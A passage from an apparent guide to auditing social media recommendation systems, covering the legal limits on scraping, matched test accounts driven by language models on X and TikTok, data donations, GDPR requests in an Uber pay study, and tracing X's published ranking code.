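A company can still sue for breach of contract, because terms of service can be a binding agreement under state law whether or not breaking them is a crime. The data company hiQ scraped public profiles on LinkedIn. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public pages probably didn't violate the CFAA. But that November a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment.

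A contract binds only those who have agreed to it, and only to what it says. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that the terms of Facebook and Instagram didn't forbid scraping public pages while logged out. An auditor who sends queries without an account is therefore less likely to breach a contract than one who signs up and accepts the terms, though companies can rewrite their terms.

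Companies can also use other laws. In December 2025, less than two weeks after Grossman and colleagues collected their data, Google sued SerpApi under copyright law, alleging that it had got around technical protections on Google's results. SerpApi says it provides only what anyone can see in a browser.

### The law in the European Union

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data that is already public on their sites, in real time where technically possible. It doesn't cover services with fewer than about 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers don't have to belong to a university, but according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what they need. Their research must also concern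 systemic risks in the EU. Non-public data falls under Article 40(4), which has stricter conditions.

It also doesn't mention scraping, so a platform could argue that offering an API meets its duty and that it may forbid everything else. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, rejected that view in December 2025, when it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. One breach was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that forbade eligible researchers to scrape it. In October 2025, the Commission had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data, and AliExpress had already made binding commitments on such access.

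Privacy law still applies. If Sweeney had worked in the EU, her list of real people would have been personal data, and her notes on their race would have been in a specially protected category. EU copyright law is more permissive and lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer. A website's terms can't override that right.

### Suits against researchers

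X filed two of the best-known suits in 2023. In July it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts from X for a report on hate speech. X accused the Center of breaking its terms, improperly using another organisation's login to a data service, and picking out posts to scare off advertisers, costing X tens of millions of dollars. The Center replied that X was trying to punish it for its criticism. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer agreed and dismissed the case. X appealed.

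His reasoning protects scrapers less than the outcome suggests. On the contract claim, he held that X couldn't recover money it had lost because advertisers reacted to what the Center published. He didn't rule that researchers may ignore a ban on scraping. A platform would have a stronger case if it could show that the scraping itself had cost it money, for example by overloading its servers.

In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had published screenshots of major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and had kept refreshing the feed until the pairings appeared, so the screenshots misrepresented what ordinary users saw. Media Matters replied that the advertisements had appeared beside the posts. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss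 the case.

Both sides could be right about the facts, since a pairing can be real and still very rare. An auditor who publishes the number of attempts along with the hits gives a platform much less to complain about. But defending a lawsuit is expensive whatever its merits, and Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees in 2024 while fighting this one.

A platform can also stop an audit without suing. In 2020 Facebook demanded that researchers at New York University shut down a project in which volunteers used a browser add-on to share the political advertisements they saw. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, saying it had to protect users' privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the Commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not require this. Without their accounts, the researchers also lost access to Facebook's official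 tools for studying advertisements.

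## Running test accounts

A query from a clean browser shows what a site gives a user with no history. Feeds like those of TikTok and X depend on what a user has watched, liked and followed, so auditors need accounts with a history to study them. In an early example, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues trained online profiles to resemble people of different races and genders for *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020). The number and type of housing advertisements varied with the profile's race, and property sites' recommendations varied with its gender.

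### Building matched accounts

Ideally, the accounts differ only in the trait under study. *You See It, They Don't* (2026) examined whether Instagram shows people different comments under the same post. The researchers created a male and a female account for each of the two main American parties. All four had the same date of birth, an empty biography and a gibberish username, so Instagram couldn't infer anything from a name. Each account followed its party's politicians and did nothing else, which was enough to fill most of its feed with posts from that side.

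Training an account on TikTok takes longer. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, gave 68 accounts interests such as vaccination, climate change or US politics, most of them with a stance for or against. Each account went through these steps:

1. It searched for phrases related to its topic.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, read the title, description and soundtrack transcript of up to 51 results and picked those that fitted the account's topic and stance.
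3. The account watched these videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. It repeated the search until it had watched 25.
4. It then waited a day, so that TikTok's recommender had time to react.
5. For up to 15 days, it spent about an hour a day on the For You feed, treating matching videos in the same way and skipping the rest after a second or two.

The accounts waited briefly before skipping a video because an instant skip might have looked automated and a long pause might have looked like interest. On videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%.

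This training doesn't always work. Eight accounts trained only on US politics received 5,117 videos about it, but eight trained on climate change received six about climate change. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses some divisive topics. But the climate accounts also watched and liked any cooking video they came across, so TikTok could easily show them cooking videos instead.

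As with queries, accounts under comparison should use the same kind of device and run at the same time. Auditors usually set the location with a proxy server, a computer in the chosen place that passes on the traffic. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that some of their proxies weren't in the country the provider claimed. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, avoided this problem by using machines physically in Kyrgyzstan. It also used each account only once, so one test couldn't affect the next.

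TikTok can show very different videos to identical accounts. Mosnar and colleagues ran two at once and compared the hashtags on the videos each received. The average similarity was 10%, down from 35% in a study from more than three years earlier.

Auditors should log everything the platform shows, including what the account skips, because a log of watched videos partly reflects the account's own choices. They should also check what the platform recorded. Mosnar and colleagues used EU privacy law to request their accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing history matched their own logs almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts' likes may have had no effect, and the accounts may have been trained mostly through watch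 time.

### Identity and behaviour

Suppose an auditor creates two test accounts, one for a 65-year-old who follows gardeners and one for a 25-year-old who follows footballers. If the younger account sees more toxic posts, the cause could be its stated age or the accounts it follows. Comparing real users has the same problem, since people of different ages tend to do different things online.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, by Alessandro Morosini and colleagues, states the problem precisely. Let Y be the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts an account sees. Let S be a signal visible to the platform, such as a stated age, and let π be the rule by which the account decides what to do with each post. The usual comparison is:

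E[Y | S = s₁, π = π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π = π₀]

Here E means the average to expect over many accounts. Both the signal and the rule change between the two terms, so the difference could come from either. The researchers wanted this instead:

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

In words, Δ is how much the average outcome changes when accounts that follow the same rule show the platform a different age. These invented figures for the share of toxic posts illustrate why this matters:

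| | Behaves like the older user | Behaves like the younger user |
|---|---|---|
| States age 65 | 4% | 7% |
| States age 25 | 3% | 9% |

With behaviour held fixed, stating an older age adds 1 percentage point of toxic posts for someone who behaves like the older user and removes 2 points for someone who behaves like the younger one. Age therefore has no single effect here, and the average of the two effects is close to zero. The usual comparison lets behaviour vary along with age, so its figures of 4% for the older user and 9% for the younger one suggest that being older reduces toxic posts by 5 points.

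The accounts can click on different posts even when they follow the same rule. If the platform shows the "older" account slightly different posts on the first day, the same rule will lead to different likes. The platform uses those likes to choose later posts, so the feeds can move further apart. Δ includes both the initial difference and any later divergence it causes, because both result from the stated age.

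### Model-driven accounts on X

Morosini and colleagues did this on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a Pew Research Center classification of American voters. One was a Black woman in Tennessee, aged 18 to 29, with a bachelor's degree. She belonged to the "Outsider Left", Pew's name for a young, liberal group with little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party.

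Each persona had 80 planned accounts, which the researchers divided at random into four groups of 20. For the Tennessee woman, the groups were:

- a baseline group, whose accounts matched the persona
- a location group, with internet addresses in Arizona
- an age group, with birth dates that made the user 65 or older
- a gender group, with men's names

For all 80 accounts, GPT-4o received the same description of the young woman from Tennessee and chose how she would react to each post. The accounts differed only in what X could see. The profile pictures showed things like landscapes, so they revealed no personal details.

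Before the experiment, each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. It was then scheduled to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes each time, splitting its time equally between two feeds. X's algorithm selects and ranks the posts in the For You feed, while the Following feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. For each post, GPT-4o could like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers logged the post, its author and time, its like and reply counts, the feed, the chosen action and the model's stated reasons.

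In all, 826 of the 1,120 planned accounts got through verification. They recorded over 200,000 exposures, meaning posts that appeared on an account's screen.

The first analysis compared the two feeds. The last three columns show how much more or less common each kind of post was in For You than in Following:

| Posts | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
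|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

(An asterisk marks a change that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.)

These are relative changes, so a 39% increase from 3.9% means that about 5.4% of posts in the For You feed were toxic, or three more in every 200. The increase in toxic posts was concentrated among left-leaning personas, whereas right-leaning posts became more common for personas on both sides.

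*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a separate audit that used 120 test accounts during the same election. Right-leaning accounts gained most when X recommended posts from outside a user's network, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's behaviour produced the pattern. Neither result shows that X set out to favour the right, because For You includes posts from people the user doesn't follow, and right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular in the weeks around Donald Trump's victory.

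The length of the audit mattered too. On the accounts' first day, left-leaning posts were 21.7% less common in For You than in Following. Over the whole first week, the gap shrank to 6.2% and was no longer significant. Someone who had stopped after a day would have reported that X suppressed left-leaning posts for everyone.

The second analysis estimated Δ, using the gap between the two feeds as the outcome. Averaged over all personas, age, gender and location had little effect. Two of the 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level. An older stated age increased the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the gap for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the estimates are not precise enough to rule out every effect large enough to matter. For political posts, the plausible range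 for the effect of a male name was −1.5 to +3.3 points.

Effects on individual personas may also cancel out in the averages. When the researchers estimated each effect separately for each persona, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. For left-leaning posts, for example, the same kind of change raised the gap for some personas and lowered it for others.

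The count of 26 is weak evidence by itself, because the study compared each persona's three changed groups with one baseline group. A few odd accounts in that baseline could create several apparent effects at once. Morosini and colleagues therefore rely on joint tests of whether all the persona-level effects on an outcome could be zero. They rejected that hypothesis for all six outcomes. This supports the claim that X's response to these signals depends on the user, but with about 15 working accounts per group, it is weak evidence about any particular persona. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

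One comparison was also weaker than it looks, because one persona's original and changed locations were both in California. The researchers chose internet addresses by state, so X may not have detected any real change in location.

All of this describes X in November 2024 and says nothing directly about its feed today.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

Solarova and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea in their audit of advertising to minors. They paired each minor's test account with an adult's, aged 20 or 21, that had the same gender and interest. They kept the age gap small so that differences in taste between generations wouldn't matter. The paired accounts ran at the same time through German internet addresses, and GPT-4.1 chose their videos by the same rule. A difference between paired accounts therefore points to the stated age, and a difference between accounts of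 the same age points to their interests.

TikTok showed the six accounts 7,095 videos, and the researchers' software classified 1,346 of them as advertising of some kind. The adults' accounts received 515 advertisements bought through TikTok, and the minors' accounts received 28. In the beauty pair, however, the minor's account received 21 and the adult's received 6, so an auditor with only that pair would have drawn the opposite conclusion about age.

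Age made much less difference to promotions by creators and brands that hadn't paid TikTok to show them. The table gives the share that matched each account's interest:

| Interest | Minor | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 136 of 148 (92%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |
| Fitness | 40 of 45 (89%) | 214 of 233 (92%) |
| Gaming | 41 of 44 (93%) | 82 of 93 (88%) |

Of the 237 promotions shown to minors, 223 had no label identifying them as commercial.

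The fitness accounts were male and the others female, so gender might explain some of the differences between interests. But it can't explain the gaming result, which is almost certainly due to interest. The beauty and gaming accounts for minors both had profiles of 16-year-old girls, and the beauty account received no gaming promotions.

The accounts probably raised these percentages by watching and liking everything on their topic, including promotions. A teenager who scrolled past the promotions might see fewer of them.

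### Whether model-driven accounts behave like people

Some of the accounts on X behaved strangely. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and ignored 37%. In 243,259 decisions, they followed only 13 authors. GPT-4o was instructed to react to at least 20% of posts, but it reacted to about 63%. The accounts also viewed only about 25 posts a day, which is very slow if they browsed for anything close to 80 minutes.

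A more detailed persona may not help much. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two people watching short videos and tried to predict how long they would watch each one. For the first person, removing the persona description from their best model raised its relative error by only 3%, while removing the training on that person's actual viewing raised it by 88%. For the second person, training reduced the relative error, but the predictions were off by 19 seconds on average with or without it.

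Survey research supports the same conclusion. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested models given descriptions of real people. The models' average answers tracked the human averages, but the models captured only about a tenth of individuals' lasting differences from the average on particular questions. They captured about a quarter of these differences on support for government policies, but less than 1% on other questions in the same survey. If this carries over to social media, the personas on X were probably more lifelike when they reacted to politics than to sport or cooking.

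Some evidence, however, points the other way. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) put 13,835 model-driven users on a simulated version of Twitter. When they added news posts to the feeds, engagement with news rose, as attention to news had in an experiment with people. But they left out more than 1,000 simulated users who never reacted to anything, and silent users are common on real platforms. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace human participants.

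Morosini and colleagues reply that their method only needs accounts that all follow the same rule and are realistic enough for X to personalise their feeds, not faithful imitations. If GPT-4o reads too many replies, it does so in every group, and the excess cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's results from another's.

Subtraction works if the model's odd habit shifts every group's result by the same amount. But the researchers' own results suggest that X's response to a stated age or gender depends on how the user behaves. If so, it may also depend on how many replies the user reads, and then subtraction won't remove the problem. The audit can show that X reacts to these signals for some users, but the size of the effect for real people remains uncertain. The researchers accept that the model's habits may also have influenced the size of the differences between the two feeds.

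### Detection by the platform

Platforms look for automated accounts because spammers and propagandists use them too. To avoid suspicion, Morosini and colleagues created their accounts gradually, started sessions at random times and paused between actions. X still locked some accounts until they confirmed an email address, so the researchers wrote a program to do that. The average account was active for 13 of the 24 days.

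Avoiding bans seems to take both luck and preparation. TikTok banned five accounts run by Mosnar and colleagues towards the end of their audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. They suspect that the misplaced proxies led TikTok to detect the accounts. Pecher and colleagues, from the same institute, later ran 68 accounts without losing any.

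Auditors can see when a platform bans a test account, but they may not notice if it leaves a suspected account running and ignores its likes or gives it an unusual feed. Using matched accounts offers some protection, since the comparison still works if the platform is equally suspicious of both groups.

It isn't clear that X did. The location group lost 32% of its planned accounts before the experiment began, and the baseline group lost 22%. Morosini and colleagues argue that such losses can't bias the results because all accounts of a persona follow the same rule. Those accounts do behave alike, but the survivors may have had less suspicious names or internet addresses, which X could also see. Reassuringly, the accounts that started stayed active for about the same length of time in all four groups.

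New accounts can skew results even if nobody detects them. A recommender has to experiment more with a user it has little data on, so it may rely more on a stated age than it would after years of clicks. The Morosini, Pecher and Solarova teams all acknowledge that established users might get different results.

### Effects on the platform and its users

Test accounts also disturb the feeds they measure. Morosini and colleagues' accounts on X left about 14,000 likes on real posts, though the team limited the effect by having the accounts post nothing. Pecher's team and Solarova's team both kept the number of accounts small. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used TikTok and Instagram accounts that only viewed and liked content, with pauses like those of a person scrolling.

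These are reasonable precautions. A few extra likes hardly matter to a post that has thousands, though they could matter more to a post with ten. The accounts may also influence one another. If 80 accounts with the same persona like the same posts, a recommender that groups users by taste may treat them as one audience and show them similar things. Any difference due to age or gender would then look smaller than it is.

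The ethical problem is greater when accounts deal with people directly. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a 2011 experiment in which 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users, who didn't know the accounts were fake. It recommends that an ethics board review such studies and that researchers tell the users afterwards. Auditors whose accounts only watch and like posts rarely tell users afterwards, and it would be hard to know whom to tell when thousands of likes are spread over strangers' posts.

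## Collecting records from real users

Test accounts are usually only days or weeks old, while real users may have years of history on a service. Bodo and colleagues warn that an effect found with simulated users may not exist outside the simulation, and that only a comparison with real users can show whether it does. Auditors get records from real users in four main ways: paying people to carry out set tasks, recording what people see with a browser add-on, asking them to donate files they have downloaded from the service, or helping them make formal requests for their data under EU law.

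### Recruited people and set tasks

In a crowdsourced audit, the auditor writes a list of tasks, pays people on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to do them and send back the results, and compares what different people got. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) mentions researchers who hired testers this way to check big online shops for price discrimination.

Sandvig and colleagues called this the most promising design in 2014, for practical reasons as well as the legal one. A crowdsourcing site can supply enough testers to collect a lot of data quickly, which a few research assistants can't do. The auditor also chooses the tasks, which makes causes easier to find than when users just report what they happened to see. Testers don't have to act as themselves, so they can look into sensitive subjects without revealing anything about their own lives.

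Paid testers were expensive, so Sandvig and colleagues hoped that volunteers might sometimes replace them. They pointed to BiddingForTravel, a website where people who bid for hotel rooms on Priceline told each other which bids had worked. From these reports, users came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

Auditors have mostly chosen other methods, as Bandy's review showed. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 platform audits published through the end of 2024. In 87, researchers scraped results without imitating any particular kind of user, and in 48 they imitated users with specific characteristics. Test accounts give auditors more control than real users do, and they don't have to be recruited. The legal advantage of using real people has also shrunk, because American courts and prosecutors now read the computer-misuse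 law more narrowly.

Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, recruited people because they wanted to know what YouTube showed users with ordinary, complicated histories. YouTube had said it wouldn't prominently recommend false claims about fraud in the 2020 US election. Two years after the election, 99 recruits installed an add-on that ran 88 searches about it from their accounts over nine days. The add-on also opened 45 videos, 15 supporting the false claims, 15 opposing them and 15 neutral, and followed the next five videos YouTube lined up after each one. It did the same in an incognito window to show what YouTube would recommend without the person's history.

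The search results were almost the same in both windows, and more of them opposed the false claims than supported them. The recommended videos differed a lot. Recommendations shown after a video supporting the fraud claims contained more misinformation than the others, though still not much. A clean browser would therefore have been good enough for studying the search results, but not the recommendations.

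In this design, the recruits supply their accounts and a program operates them. This loses most of the legal advantage that Sandvig and colleagues saw in human testers. The recruits also take a risk, since playing conspiracy videos from someone's account could change what YouTube recommends to that person later.

People can notice problems that the auditor didn't think to test for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites research in which everyday users found harms that audits had missed. But participants often disagree, and some reason from folk theories about how a system works, so their reports are more useful for finding possible problems than for measuring them.

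### Browser add-ons

An add-on can also simply record pages while the user who installed it browses as usual. It copies the relevant parts of each page and sends them to the auditor.

Collecting users' records avoids relying on their memory and honesty. Sandvig and colleagues note that social pressure can produce error rates as high as 50% in survey questions about behaviour, such as whether someone voted. People also make mistakes about things they have little reason to hide. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' estimates with TikTok's records. Only about 60% of users correctly reported how much time they spent on the app, even with a 25% margin of error. They tended to overestimate the time and underestimate how often they used the app.

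Add-ons can't record anything from before the person installed them, and they generally miss what people see in phone apps. A platform can also shut a project down, as Facebook did with the one at New York University.

### An experiment on people's feeds

An add-on that can read a page can also change it, which lets outsiders run experiments on real users without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign to test whether hostile political posts make people feel colder towards the other party. *Science* published the final version of their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025.

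When a participant opened the For You feed, the add-on intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The server then sent back the reordered feed. This took about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The control groups had the same delay, so it couldn't explain any difference in the results.

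The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two experiments, and then to a treatment or control group within it. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. For the next seven, the add-on pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one treatment group. For the other, it inserted extra flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before the experiment and the day after it ended:

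| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, compared with control | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both effects are small, and both intervals nearly include zero, so neither experiment would be very convincing alone. Together they are more convincing because feelings moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the add-on affecting their experience on X, so it's likely that few adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

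Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, but they don't know how long the effects last. Participants surveyed inside the feed also reported changes in anger and sadness, but these were no longer detectable after the experiment.

Because people were assigned to groups at random, the experiment is good evidence that the hostile posts changed their feelings. It didn't include a neutral ranking, so it doesn't show that X's ranking makes people more hostile than a neutral one would.

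### Donated downloads

Many platforms let users download a file of their own history, which can cover months or years before the audit began. A data donation usually goes like this:

1. The user requests the file in the app's settings. TikTok takes a few days to prepare it, according to *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023).
2. The user downloads the file, and a program, ideally on the user's own device, extracts only what the study needs.
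3. The user checks the extract and decides whether to send it.
4. The auditor looks up the content, since a viewing history may contain only links and times.

For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), researchers paid TikTok users $15 each for viewing histories covering 170 to 450 days. The files didn't include how long anyone had watched each video, so the researchers had to infer it. They could get details of only about 70% of the videos in each person's history. If TikTok had removed many of the others for breaking its rules, an audit of harmful content would miss some of the relevant videos.

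Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, tested how complete these files are. They ran a test account on each of three platforms, logged what it watched in nearly 30 sessions, and compared the logs with the downloaded files. They also collected files from real users in eight countries.

| Platform | Period covered by viewing history | Logged videos found in the file |
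|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Life of the account | 99.5% |
| TikTok | About 6 months for some users, 15 for others | 100% |
| Instagram | One or two weeks | All from the home feed, none from Reels |

Going by the file, someone who spent an evening on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, would therefore seem to have watched nothing, although any Reels they had liked would still be listed. Entries can also disappear over time. A later download from YouTube lacked 12% of the entries in an earlier one, and most of the missing entries were advertisements.

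Even TikTok's perfect score may not apply to every account, since Mosnar and colleagues had found likes missing from most of their test accounts' files. Auditors can check files fairly easily by comparing them with screen recordings. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction*, people recorded their screens while they watched TikTok, and the videos they watched exactly matched those listed in their files.

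None of the three platforms' files explains why the user saw a particular advertisement, and TikTok's doesn't even mark which videos were advertisements.

### Formal requests and the Uber study

Platforms offer these downloads largely because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 15 lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and an explanation of why it has the data, how long it will keep them and who else receives them. The organisation has a month to reply. Article 20 lets people take some of their data to another service in machine-readable form. A formal request takes more work than clicking a download button, but it also works with companies that have no such button, and it can produce records from internal systems that users never see.

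In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used such requests to audit Uber in the UK, where people have similar rights. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the rest of the country. Under this system, Uber set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid.

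The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data. Drivers authorised it to request their data from Uber, which typically sent back 40 to 45 files per driver. Nothing in the files linked a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched them by time. They removed names and replaced Uber's driver numbers with codes. Fifteen drivers also joined a session to help decide what to measure. The final dataset covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

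| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting it | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They allow for inflation but not for costs such as fuel. The drop in pay was much larger when the researchers counted waiting time, because drivers were waiting longer. Uber's share also varied widely between trips. On some it took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

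According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber replied that it didn't recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip, and that its average share had "remained stable for several years". The study's mean supports the last claim, but a mean can stay stable while Uber's share changes for most drivers. If Uber keeps 29% of four fares and 9% of a fifth, its mean share is 25% and its median share is 29%.

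From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, the field in the records that had shown the passenger's fare apparently contained something else. The figures for Uber's share therefore leave out the year just before dynamic pricing.

The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score means the model did worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, but one trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. The models seem to have been unstable, so their failures may be weak evidence about Uber's pricing or whether drivers could still rely on experience.

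The researchers also looked at 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them, or 82%. That share can't be assumed to hold for all of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, because the volunteers had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for drivers and may have been more likely to have had problems with Uber. The group of 114 also excludes anyone who quit during those two years, and those drivers may have fared worse.

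The study also cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers could all have changed at the same time, and there was no comparison group of drivers who kept the old system. The evidence about the variation in Uber's share is stronger, since Uber had previously charged a fixed percentage. Even an unrepresentative sample can prove that Uber took more than half of some fares.

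The BBC reported that the study was commissioned by Worker Info Exchange, which is run by a former Uber driver who had campaigned against the company over workers' rights. The University of Oxford (2025) called the study a collaboration. The researchers have published their code and data, so others can check the calculations, but not how the volunteers differ from other drivers.

Other auditors may find this hard to repeat. Binns and colleagues say that getting companies to answer requests often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

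### Who takes part

People who agree to donate their data often don't finish. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those did so, or roughly 27% of the whole group. People who trusted researchers were more likely to succeed. In a study of four platforms, TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of the other three, so a difference between platforms may partly reflect who donated.

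In the experiment on X, too, only 1,256 of the 5,626 people who started the screening task finished the study. Many of the rest had an unsupported device or browser, and others saw too little political content to qualify. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random after the screening, these early losses don't bias the comparison between groups. But the effect could be different for people who use X on their phones or rarely see political posts.

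Auditors can give more weight to volunteers from under-represented groups, such as older people. This works for traits they can measure, but Binns and colleagues couldn't have used it to find out how much unhappier their volunteers were than other drivers of the same age.

### Other people in the records

A donated file can contain messages from friends, photographs of relatives and the names of people who don't know about the audit. The donor can consent to sharing their own data, but not on behalf of these other people.

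The safest approach is not to collect private material. Karnam and colleagues' donation website didn't take private messages, and it removed personal details in the browser before sending anything. Zhao and colleagues describe two tools that also work on the donor's device. Port extracts only the items the researchers specify. Dona, designed for chats, deletes the text of messages and keeps details such as their times and lengths.

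Dona's output shows whether two people write to each other equally often, but not whether they are kind or cruel. Auditors of harassment need the text of the messages. Software can remove names and phone numbers from it, but may miss a nickname or a reference to a local event that would identify someone. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep even the cleaned messages on a protected system and limit access to approved members of each study.

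## Reading the source code

Queries, test accounts and users' records show what a system did, but seldom which part of it was responsible. The source code may not show this either. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues warned that a disclosed algorithm won't contain a line that checks whether someone is white and then discriminates. A program's behavior also depends on its data and its settings, such as those in Facebook's database of app permissions.

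Suppose a lender's program approves anyone who has lived at the same address for at least three years. The rule doesn't mention age. Whether it turns away more young people than old people depends on how often each group moves house, so an auditor needs data about the applicants as well as the code.

Sandvig and colleagues gave the example of Reddit, which published most of its code. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of the ranking code did, and some people tested it by feeding it data and checking the output. Reddit kept its "vote fuzzing" code secret because spammers could have used it to attack the site. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed giving such code to trusted experts instead of the public. That would keep it from spammers, but the experts would still need the data.

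### Tracing decisions back through X's code

Source code audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that only one of the 176 audits Urman and colleagues reviewed had worked from source code. That audit studied 59 mobile news apps. Bekavac and Mayer then audited the recommender system of X, which had published much of its code in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. When X first released the code, its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

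The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,230 hours to read it all, and would still miss the settings and models that X left out. Bekavac and Mayer instead started from what users see and worked backwards:

1. They listed the components that X's help pages and staff described as live or recently changed.
2. They opened the code that assembles the For You timeline and followed its connections to each component on the list.
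3. They checked that the timeline's code really reaches the component, and set it aside if not.
4. They traced every piece of information that the component uses to its origin, until they either found the origin in the release or the trail left the release.
5. They classified the component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded each point where the trail left the release as a "dead end".

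The auditors used X's public statements only to decide where to look. They based every claim about the code on one fixed version, which they archived so that others can check the same lines.

Their method is easiest to follow with a single post. Say that a user with a blue tick, which people get by paying for a subscription, replies to someone, and X considers showing the reply to a person who doesn't follow that user. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and drops any that are more than 48 hours old. A model called Navi then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

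score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The code multiplies the post's score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score.

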